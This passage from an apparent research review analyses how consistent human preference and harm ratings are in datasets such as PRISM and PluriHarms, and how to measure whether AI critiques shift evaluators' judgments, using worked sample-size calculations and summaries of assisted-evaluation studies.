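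Answers also seem to become more stable with practice. In the moral study, the correlation between consecutive rounds rose from 0.66 to 0.74. People's choices between lotteries often become more consistent with repetition too, although some people stay erratic. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people judged morally equivalent cases more consistently when they could answer again. People may have been partly working out their preferences as they answered, but they may also have remembered earlier answers or become better at recognizing a preference they already had.

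### A taxonomy of answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether evaluators have preferences before working out how to combine them. They sort answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | How to recognize it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person answers differently when asked again | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer changes with the wording | Ask more carefully |
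| Measurement artifact | The answer makes no sense for the content, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the evaluators |
| Genuine preference | The answer survives these checks | Train on it |

If Ana thinks two letters are equally good, she will repeat her choice only half the time, and the first row of the taxonomy would misclassify her answers as non-attitudes. An evaluator whose queue contained mostly close calls would seem to have no preferences at all. A better check would be whether an evaluator's consistency rises as the outputs become more different. It should rise if she has preferences and stay at 50 percent if she doesn't.

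The taxonomy's advice also matters in practice, because discarding every unstable answer would remove many comparisons between closely matched responses. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model got worse when they discarded low-confidence answers.

### Identical replies in PRISM

One of the two datasets comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing. People rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number.

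Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person scored similar material differently. They found 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them (19.9 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those pairs also had identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply more than the other.

The researchers then took the 44 pairs in which the same model had written the identical replies, and classified each one themselves:

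| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

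The greeting is a striking example because it is hard to imagine why the same "Hi there!" would seem terrible once and perfect another time. But the table doesn't show that 57 percent of ratings are non-attitudes, or even that 57 percent of unstable ratings are. All 44 pairs were included because their scores differed by at least 15 points. That many large differences would be alarming if people had rated 100 identical replies twice, but if they had rated 1,000 twice, it would be 4.4 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues say in an appendix that they can't estimate how common each kind is, and they don't publish the number of identical repeats in which the scores stayed close.

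Many of these pairs may be identical replies shown side by side rather than repeats over time. In Kirk and colleagues' design, up to four different models answer a person's opening message. After that, the person sees two replies at a time from the model they scored highest. The model generates both with some randomness, but short replies can easily come out the same. One of the supposed non-attitudes is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing, which the same person scored 100 and 50. The two identical replies were probably on the screen together, since this person is unlikely to have had two conversations about investing, sent the same thanks in both and received the same reply.

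Someone shown two identical replies might score one and ignore the other. That would be odd, but it wouldn't be a change of mind. Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, four include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of those scores may come from people who never moved it. The task took 70 minutes on average, so a few skipped sliders wouldn't be surprising.

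The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 pairs with greetings or other generic content as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. But they had decided beforehand that non-attitudes typically occur where no preference is plausible, as with greetings, so the link between content and category mostly reflects their coding rules.

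### Why the median in PRISM is 56.4 percent

In an appendix analysis of the same dataset, PRISM, 56.4 percent of the median person's similar pairs differed by at least 15 points, compared with 19.9 percent of all pairs in the main analysis. The appendix's pooled rate is 54.9 percent, so taking a median across people instead of pooling their pairs explains little of the gap.

The appendix uses a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 26,582 have prompts with a similarity score of 1.00. Participants sent only 27,172 messages in the whole project. They can't have retyped their own messages often enough to produce that many matches, so most of the pairs are almost certainly two different replies to one message. People scored those replies differently because they liked one more, which is what Kirk and colleagues asked them to show. The 56.4 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence of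 inconsistency.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The other dataset is better suited to testing wording. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful all 150 prompts were once, from 0 for a question about the weather to 100 for a request about trafficking children.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of them (35.7 percent). But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was worse than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about teenagers. Such pairs aren't surprising, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed two versions of the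 same prompt into the final set.

In about 106 of the 240 cases, people had given the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse. The prevalence figure counts these cases as inconsistencies, while another table in the same paper counts them as consistent answers.

The remaining three pairs make the same request in different words:

| Request | Average scores | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
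|---|---|---|
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person scored the two versions of the reactor prompt 100 and 0. The first was a request for steps to override the boron controls and increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second was a request for a plan to maximize power by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

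The reactor pair is the best evidence of a wording effect, because the average fell by 15 points. Even so, people may have thought the requests differed. "Ignoring alarms" sounds like sabotage, and "maximize power output" could sound like an engineering problem to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor.

The app pair looks more like noise. More than a fifth of people gave the two versions very different scores, but the averages were almost equal, so the differences in each direction roughly cancelled out. Different people might have reacted to the wording in opposite ways, but the same pattern could also appear if everyone had rated one version twice. Nobody did that, so it is unknown how much the rewording added to the differences.

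Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with 15 participants and two reworded pairs. Scores shifted significantly on one pair (p = 0.025) but not on the other. This survey had no word-for-word repeats either.

### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent people affect the verdict on a prompt. They repeatedly drew five people's ratings and called a prompt harmful if most were above 50. According to the main text, leaving out the more inconsistent people changed the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

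In the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent) flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters was used, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half was used. The headline figure of 18.7 percent seems to add these together, for 28 flips, but a developer who used only the more consistent raters, as recommended, would see 11.3 percent of verdicts flip.

That is still a lot of changed verdicts, but they were unusually easy to change on these prompts. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline cases, with 64 percent of the prompts from the middle three of the 11 harm levels. Verdicts on such prompts can change just because a different five people vote, so the filter's effect should be compared with the effect of drawing another five people at random.

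The filter measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, compared with their scores on random sets of prompts, and not whether they would repeat their answers. Suppose Ana scores four child-safety prompts 90, 95, 90 and 95, while Ben scores them 20, 50, 70 and 95 because he thinks some are much worse than others. If their scores varied equally across the whole dataset, Ben would look less consistent than Ana, even if he would give the same scores next month. This could also help explain why people with high inconsistency scores rated prompts as less harmful on average, because the scores of someone who rates nearly everything on a harmful theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

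### Inattention, better noise models and averaging

The simplest objection is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the PluriHarms raters had passed attention checks and scored the obvious cases sensibly, so inattention shouldn't affect only the reworded pairs. This is a reasonable argument against widespread carelessness, but someone who passes every check can still misread one prompt in 150. Noise also shows less on obvious cases, because scores near 0 can only move up. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention wouldn't produce non-attitudes on greetings and constructed preferences on political questions, but that pattern came largely from their own coding rules.

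Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea that reward models only need a better description of noise, but they stress that some errors depend on the wording or design of the task and so aren't random. A model could include a separate term for the effect of wording. However, estimating that term requires the same comparison in several wordings, and most preference datasets use only one.

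Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the argument that errors cancel out across many thousands of answers, because systematic errors don't cancel. They allow that these errors might be harmless in ordinary use, or that models might learn the right patterns anyway. Assistants trained with RLHF do seem useful, but the human evaluations that make them look good could share the errors of the training data.

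Averaging reduces the effect of some kinds of unstable answer more than others. Suppose 70 percent of evaluators pick output A 90 percent of the time, and the other 30 percent have no preference and toss a coin. The recorded share for A is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 78 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 2.2 points in the first group to 1.3 overall, but A still wins. If the other 30 percent instead all pick B because they construct their preference from a feature the instructions happen to mention, A's share falls to 63 percent and its lead to 0.5. So non-attitudes, which contain no information, may do less damage than preferences that many people construct in the same way.

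A developer could measure the second problem by repeating some comparisons word for word and others with reworded instructions, then checking whether people change more of their answers after the rewording.

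## How large must a shift under AI assistance be to show above the noise?

If about a third of answers change without help, a study with 360 comparisons per group can reliably detect an effect of AI assistance only if assistance raises that share by about ten percentage points or more. Counting changed answers can also miss a large shift, because assistance may make some preferences firmer while weakening others. In most experiments on assisted evaluators, no one judged the same item twice without help, so the results can't show how many of an evaluator's changes the AI caused.

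### What would have changed anyway

Suppose Ana chooses a blunt rent letter over a polite one on Monday. On Thursday she sees the same two letters with an AI's critique, which points out that the blunt one never mentions the date of the last increase, and she picks the polite one. The critique may have changed her mind, but she might also have switched without it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged chat replies again after three days changed 32 percent of their choices without any help. If 100 evaluators do the same as Ana and 40 change their answer, about 32 might have changed it anyway.

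The right baseline is a second group that also judges everything twice but gets no AI assistance either time. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, show both groups the same pairs and leave the same interval between rounds. They can then attribute only the extra changes in the assisted group to the assistance.

A baseline borrowed from another study is much weaker. If 42 percent of answers changed with AI help, the 32 percent figure would be too uncertain to show whether the AI had any effect.

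The baseline also depends on what people see the second time. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after four weeks with both the AI's output and their own first answers in view. People probably repeat an answer more often when they can see it, so a control group for that study would need to see its first answers too.

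Practice can also look like an effect of assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Unaided workers were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first wave and 82.7 percent in the last, when the pool had more experience. A combined system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and the workers' majority vote when it wasn't. This system was right 91.3 percent of the time when the workers had seen evidence gathered by the AI and 89.3 percent when they had worked alone. But those unaided votes came from the first wave and the assisted votes from a later one. With unaided votes from the last wave, the system reached 90.3 percent, so practice may explain about half of the two-point gain.

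A common measure of reliance on AI has the same weakness. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AIs, uses the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends the polite letter, which Ana picks 80 percent of the time on her own. She picks the blunt letter first 20 percent of the time, and if asked again she would switch to the polite one in 80 percent of those cases. So 16 percent of her answers would count as switches towards the AI even if she never saw its advice. People who revise an answer seconds after giving it will switch less often than that, but measuring how much less requires a control group.

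### How many comparisons it takes

Let f1 be the share of answers that change without help and f2 the share that change with it. The number of comparisons each group needs is approximately

n = 7.85 × [f1(1 − f1) + f2(1 − f2)] / (f2 − f1)²

The 7.85 comes from setting the test, by convention, to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time when assistance has no effect and to detect a real difference of the stated size 80 percent of the time.

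| Answers that change without help | Answers that change with help | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 42% | 360 |
| 32% | 37% | 1,400 |
| 32% | 34% | 8,700 |
| 15% | 25% | 250 |
| 15% | 20% | 900 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A shift is easier to detect when evaluators are more consistent, which is one reason to use clear instructions and pairs that differ noticeably.

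A ten-point rise in changed answers requires a shift in preference of more than ten points. If Ana picks her favourite letter 80 percent of the time, she changes her answer on 32 percent of second looks (2 × 0.80 × 0.20). For that rate to reach 42 percent, the AI's help has to lower her chance of picking the favourite on the second look from 80 to 63 percent.

These sample sizes assume that every comparison is independent, which they usually aren't. Ana may follow nearly every critique and Ben may ignore them all, so 30 comparisons from Ana mostly provide information about Ana. If each evaluator makes m comparisons, and the correlation between one evaluator's changes is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many comparisons. With a correlation of 0.1, the first row of the table becomes:

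| Comparisons per evaluator | Comparisons per group | Evaluators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 360 |
| 10 | 680 | 68 |
| 30 | 1,400 | 47 |
| 100 | 3,900 | 39 |

This study would need at least 36 people per group, however many comparisons each person makes. It would also need enough different pairs of letters, because 360 people judging one pair would reveal very little about any other pair.

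Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show the effect in real data in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. In one task, people decided whether an AI assistant was being deceptive. The margin of error for the accuracy of unaided majority votes ran from 42 to 52 percent when it allowed only for the choice of questions. For individual answers, it ran from 39 to 53 percent when it also allowed for the choice of people.

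A study can recover some of the lost precision by having every evaluator repeat some pairs with AI assistance and others without it. Each evaluator's general tendency to waver then affects both sides of the comparison. However, evaluators may learn from the critiques of the assisted pairs to look for new things in the unassisted ones.

### Close calls hide a shift

When an evaluator has no preference between two responses, the share of changed answers is 50 percent whatever the AI does. If Ana has no preference between a blunt letter and a polite one, she changes her answer on half of her second looks without any help. If a critique completely convinces her that the polite letter is better, she still changes her answer half the time, because she chose the blunt letter first half the time.

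Mixing toss-ups with clear cases therefore greatly increases the number of comparisons needed. Suppose half the pairs are toss-ups, and people change their answers on 50 percent of those and 14 percent of the rest, or 32 percent overall. If AI help raises the 14 percent to 24 percent, the overall rate rises only to 37 percent, and detecting that takes 1,400 comparisons per group. Detecting the change in the clear cases alone takes about 240.

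Researchers have to sort the pairs by how close the choice is before anyone sees the AI's help, for instance using how strongly evaluators said they preferred their first choice or how evenly a separate group split. They need a different measure for the close pairs, because a critique may influence those choices most.

### Moving an answer and making it firmer

Assistance can change which letter Ana prefers, how consistently she picks it, or both. The share of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these effects. In the table, "alone" and "with help" are her chances of picking the blunt letter, and she always makes her first choice without help.

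| Effect of the AI's help | Alone | With help | Changes on an unaided second look | Changes on an aided second look | Same answer on two aided looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Makes her firmer | 80% | 95% | 32% | 23% | 90.5% |
| Makes her unsure | 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses her preference | 80% | 20% | 32% | 68% | 68% |
| Settles a toss-up | 50% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 90.5% |

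AI help that makes Ana's preference firmer lowers the number of answers she changes, and help that weakens or reverses it usually raises that number, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose critiques raise her chance of choosing the response she usually prefers from 80 to 95 percent on half the pairs and lower it from 80 to 65 percent on the other half. She then changes 23 percent of her answers on the first half and 41 percent on the second. The average is 32 percent, the same as her unaided rate, even though the critiques shifted her preference by 15 points on every pair.

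Counting the changes in each direction, as McNemar's test does for drift, helps when the researcher knows which output each critique favours. Many critiques favour neither output, and a summary of a long document may not favour one either.

### Judging twice with help and twice without

A fuller design has each evaluator judge every pair four times, twice alone and twice with help. This gives three rates: how often the two unaided answers match, how often the two aided answers match, and how often an unaided answer matches an aided one. The identity that separated Ana's opinions from Ben's also works for one person in two conditions:

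mean of the two retest agreements − agreement across conditions = mean squared shift

(This application is derived here and doesn't come from any of the studies.)

Suppose unaided answers match 68 percent of the time, aided answers match 80 percent of the time, and answers across the two conditions match 66 percent of the time. Then

(0.68 + 0.80) / 2 − 0.66 = 0.08

and the square root of 0.08 is about 0.28. The AI's help typically moved choice probabilities by 28 percentage points. A study that only counted changed answers would have seen a rise from 32 to 34 percent, which takes 8,700 comparisons per group to detect.

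A typical shift of 28 points could mean that every pair moved by 28 points, or that one pair in eight moved by 80 points and the rest did not move. A move from 80 to 95 percent also counts as a shift, even though Ana's favourite stays the same. The retest rates help to interpret the result, since the aided answers in this example were also more consistent.

With four answers per pair, the mean squared shift can be calculated from counts of pairs. A pair is a complete reversal if the evaluator gave one answer both times alone and the other both times with help. The mean squared shift is the number of complete reversals, minus half the number of pairs on which the evaluator wavered in both conditions, all divided by the total number of pairs. If evaluators completely reverse on 17 of 150 pairs and waver in both conditions on 10, the result is (17 − 5) / 150, or 0.08. The subtraction removes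 the complete reversals that noise alone would produce.

About 150 pairs, or 600 judgments, would be enough to detect a shift of this size if the answers were independent. A typical shift of 15 points would take about 1,400 pairs.

It is safer to put both unaided rounds first, because a critique Ana has already read can still influence her in a later "unaided" round. But then any drift between the early and late rounds will look like an effect of the AI. To tell them apart, the researcher can have a control group judge all four rounds without AI and compare its first two rounds with its last two in the same way. For that group, anything above zero is drift or chance.

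The result measures how much assistance changed people's choices, but not whether those choices improved. A critique that reveals a real flaw and one that misleads people can produce the same shift of 0.08.

### Three studies that asked people twice

The closest example to this design comes from radiology. In *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* (Watanabe, Retson and colleagues, 2023), seven radiologists sorted 928 pairs of mammogram images into four categories of breast density. Four weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's grade on the screen. In each session, 100 pairs appeared twice. The radiologists' agreement with themselves rose from a kappa of 0.83 to 0.95, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.70 to 0.88.

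The study measured how consistently radiologists repeated their grades both with and without AI assistance. Its main results don't include how closely each radiologist's unaided grades agreed with their own aided grades, so we can't tell from them how far the AI moved anyone. The further the kappa for that comparison fell below 0.89, the midpoint of the two retest kappas, the larger the shift would be.

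Some of the extra consistency came from the procedure. In the aided session, the radiologists said whether they agreed with the AI's grade and entered their own only if they didn't. Five of the seven accepted it at least 97 percent of the time. Anyone who does that will give matching grades on at least 94 percent of repeats, whether or not the grades are right. (Several of the researchers work for CureMetrix, which makes the software.)

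In *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Lei, Gaya and colleagues, 2025), clinicians scored how clean the bowel looked in 25 videos from a swallowed camera, then scored the same videos with AI help 8 to 24 weeks later. The study uses "intraobserver agreement" to mean the match between a clinician's unaided and aided scores. Clinicians didn't repeat the scoring in either condition, so nobody can tell how much of the mismatch is noise.

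With AI assistance, clinicians' scores fell by an average of 1.46 points on a nine-point scale. Noise doesn't usually push scores in one direction, so something else had lowered them. But the aided clinicians mainly saw the six dirtiest frames from each section of the bowel, while the unaided ones had watched the whole video. Agreement between clinicians also fell, from a kappa of 0.27 to 0.14, so assistance doesn't always increase agreement.

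In the third study (Dong, Lin and Lee 2026, *EduPanel*), twelve experts rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale.

The experts revised 17 percent of their ratings where the AI was about right and 21 percent where it showed a planted error, a difference that could be due to chance. On the planted errors, only 17 percent of the revisions moved towards the false score. The others may have been reactions against the AI or changes the experts would have made anyway. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that re-rated the videos without AI, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

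Agreement among the experts rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50 on the ratings without planted errors. Their average distance from a reference score fell by 0.14 points, from 0.87 to 0.73. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own earlier consensus.

### Agreement when everyone sees the same suggestion

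In other studies, each person judges an item only once, either with or without AI assistance. The noise affects both conditions alike, so a large difference between them is still good evidence that assistance changed the average answer. These studies can't measure how much any one person shifted, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked any crimes, accidents or disasters. Each person labelled ten different videos, five from scratch and five with segments already suggested by an AI. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement between people was 0.67 with the suggestions and 0.62 without.

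Assisted and unassisted labels matched the consensus about equally well (0.64 and 0.63), so the researchers conclude that the suggestions removed noise without distorting people's judgment. But three of the six people behind each video's consensus had seen the AI's suggestions. If the suggestions shifted those three people's labels in one direction, they shifted the consensus too. Comparing assisted people directly with unassisted people would be a better check, and others could do this with the data the researchers have released.

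*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger effect of suggestions, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, including 200 about vaccine decisions in New York, and chose which themes applied. Among workers who did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of five chose 40 percent of the themes it had suggested. Among other workers who saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87 percent. All five workers chose a suggested theme 8 percent of the time without seeing the suggestions and 28 to 38 percent of the time after seeing them.

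No plausible amount of noise explains a difference of over 40 points. The study had no repeat measurement, but its separate unaided group makes the difference strong evidence of a shift towards the AI. The shift also changed the conclusions a reader would draw from the data. A majority identified "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts when people worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing everyone the same suggestions raises agreement by itself.

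Suppose Ana and Ben each pick the better letter 75 percent of the time, independently. Now each of them copies an AI's suggestion on 60 percent of pairs and judges alone on the rest:

| | Picks the better letter | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 75% | 62.5% |
| Suggestions that are right 90% of the time | 84% | 80% |
| Suggestions chosen by coin toss | 60% | 70% |

Agreement rises in both cases, even though useless suggestions make Ana and Ben much worse judges. Discussion between evaluators is similarly ambiguous. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, a correlation measuring agreement between readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with AI help. Even a rise this large could come partly from better reading and partly from readers following the same suggestions.

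### What happens when the AI is wrong

If a task has an answer key, researchers can tell better judgment from copying the AI by looking at the items it gets wrong. OpenAI's work on critiques is an early example. In 2024 it tested CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in AI-written code. According to Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT improved individuals' performance, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone. This is evidence about catching errors and doesn't show how a critique affects a choice between two acceptable answers.

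Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI assistance with an unaided group that worked during the same period. They used 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and was right about 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3 percent of the time, against 69.3 percent for the unaided group. They did better than the unaided group where the AI's verdict was right (79.3 against 71.3 percent) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 percent). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better where the AI was right, but significantly worse than the unaided group where it was wrong.

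Shi and colleagues found the second pattern across 3,957 questions and 416 people. One group saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Another worked through smaller questions that Gemini had mostly filled in already. Overall accuracy was 62.5 percent unaided and 61.7 and 64.5 percent with assistance. But on questions the models got wrong in separate tests, accuracy fell from 36–37 percent to 21–22 percent with assistance. Each condition had different people, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random. A drop this large is unlikely to be noise, though differences between the groups could account for part of it.

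The same project included 800 comparisons of chat replies and treated the original user's preference as the correct answer. In one, a user asked about the harmful effects of music on hormones. Reply A ended by asking about a movie the user had watched, and reply B had a more general ending. All three unaided people chose A, as the user had, but all six assisted people chose B after an AI told them that the movie was out of place. Nobody in the study could see the earlier conversation, so the AI's criticism sounded reasonable.

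Noise could produce this example, even though it looks like persuasion. If all nine people had tossed coins, the chance of exactly this split would be 1 in 512, so it should appear in one or two of the 800 pairs. On the 412 pairs held back for testing, majorities matched the user's preference 46 percent of the time unaided, and 50 and 45 percent of the time with the two kinds of help. All three figures are about the 50 percent that coin tosses would give.

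A small control group can also make assistance look useless. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people evaluating answers to difficult questions, ten people without AI averaged 0.73 accuracy, and the two assisted groups averaged 0.73 and 0.74. But the best of the ten beat all 106 people in the main study, and when people vary this much, the average of ten is a poor baseline.

| Source | Unaided repeat? | Without help → with help | What the figures support |
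|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Yes, and an aided one | Retest kappa 0.83 → 0.95 | More consistent grades; size of shift unknown |
| Lei and colleagues | No | Kappa between people 0.27 → 0.14 | Lower scores, from either the AI or the shortened video |
| Dong and colleagues | No | Alpha 0.38 → 0.50 | More agreement on a second look with AI |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | No | Agreement 0.62 → 0.67 | Slightly more agreement; cause unclear |
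| Schroeder and colleagues | No, separate unaided group | Match with AI 40% → 81–87% | A large average shift towards the AI |
| Jain and colleagues | No, separate unaided group | Accuracy 69.3% → 73.3% with evidence only | A small improvement on hard items |
| Shi and colleagues | No, separate unaided group | Accuracy 36–37% → 21–22% where the AI was wrong | People probably copied some of the AI's errors |

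### Testing critiques when there is no right answer

Most preference comparisons have no answer key, so researchers can't check what happens when the AI is wrong. They can instead give groups of evaluators different critiques, each written independently. If agreement rises only among people who read the same critique, they are probably anchoring on it. Researchers could also ask people some weeks later whether they stand by their assisted choices, as the VariErr study did with labels.

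Researchers can also choose at random which letter the AI criticizes. If criticism of the blunt letter lowers its share of choices by 20 points, while equally long criticism of the polite letter lowers that letter's share by 3, evaluators are probably responding to what the critiques say. If both shares fall by 20 points, almost any criticism may persuade them.
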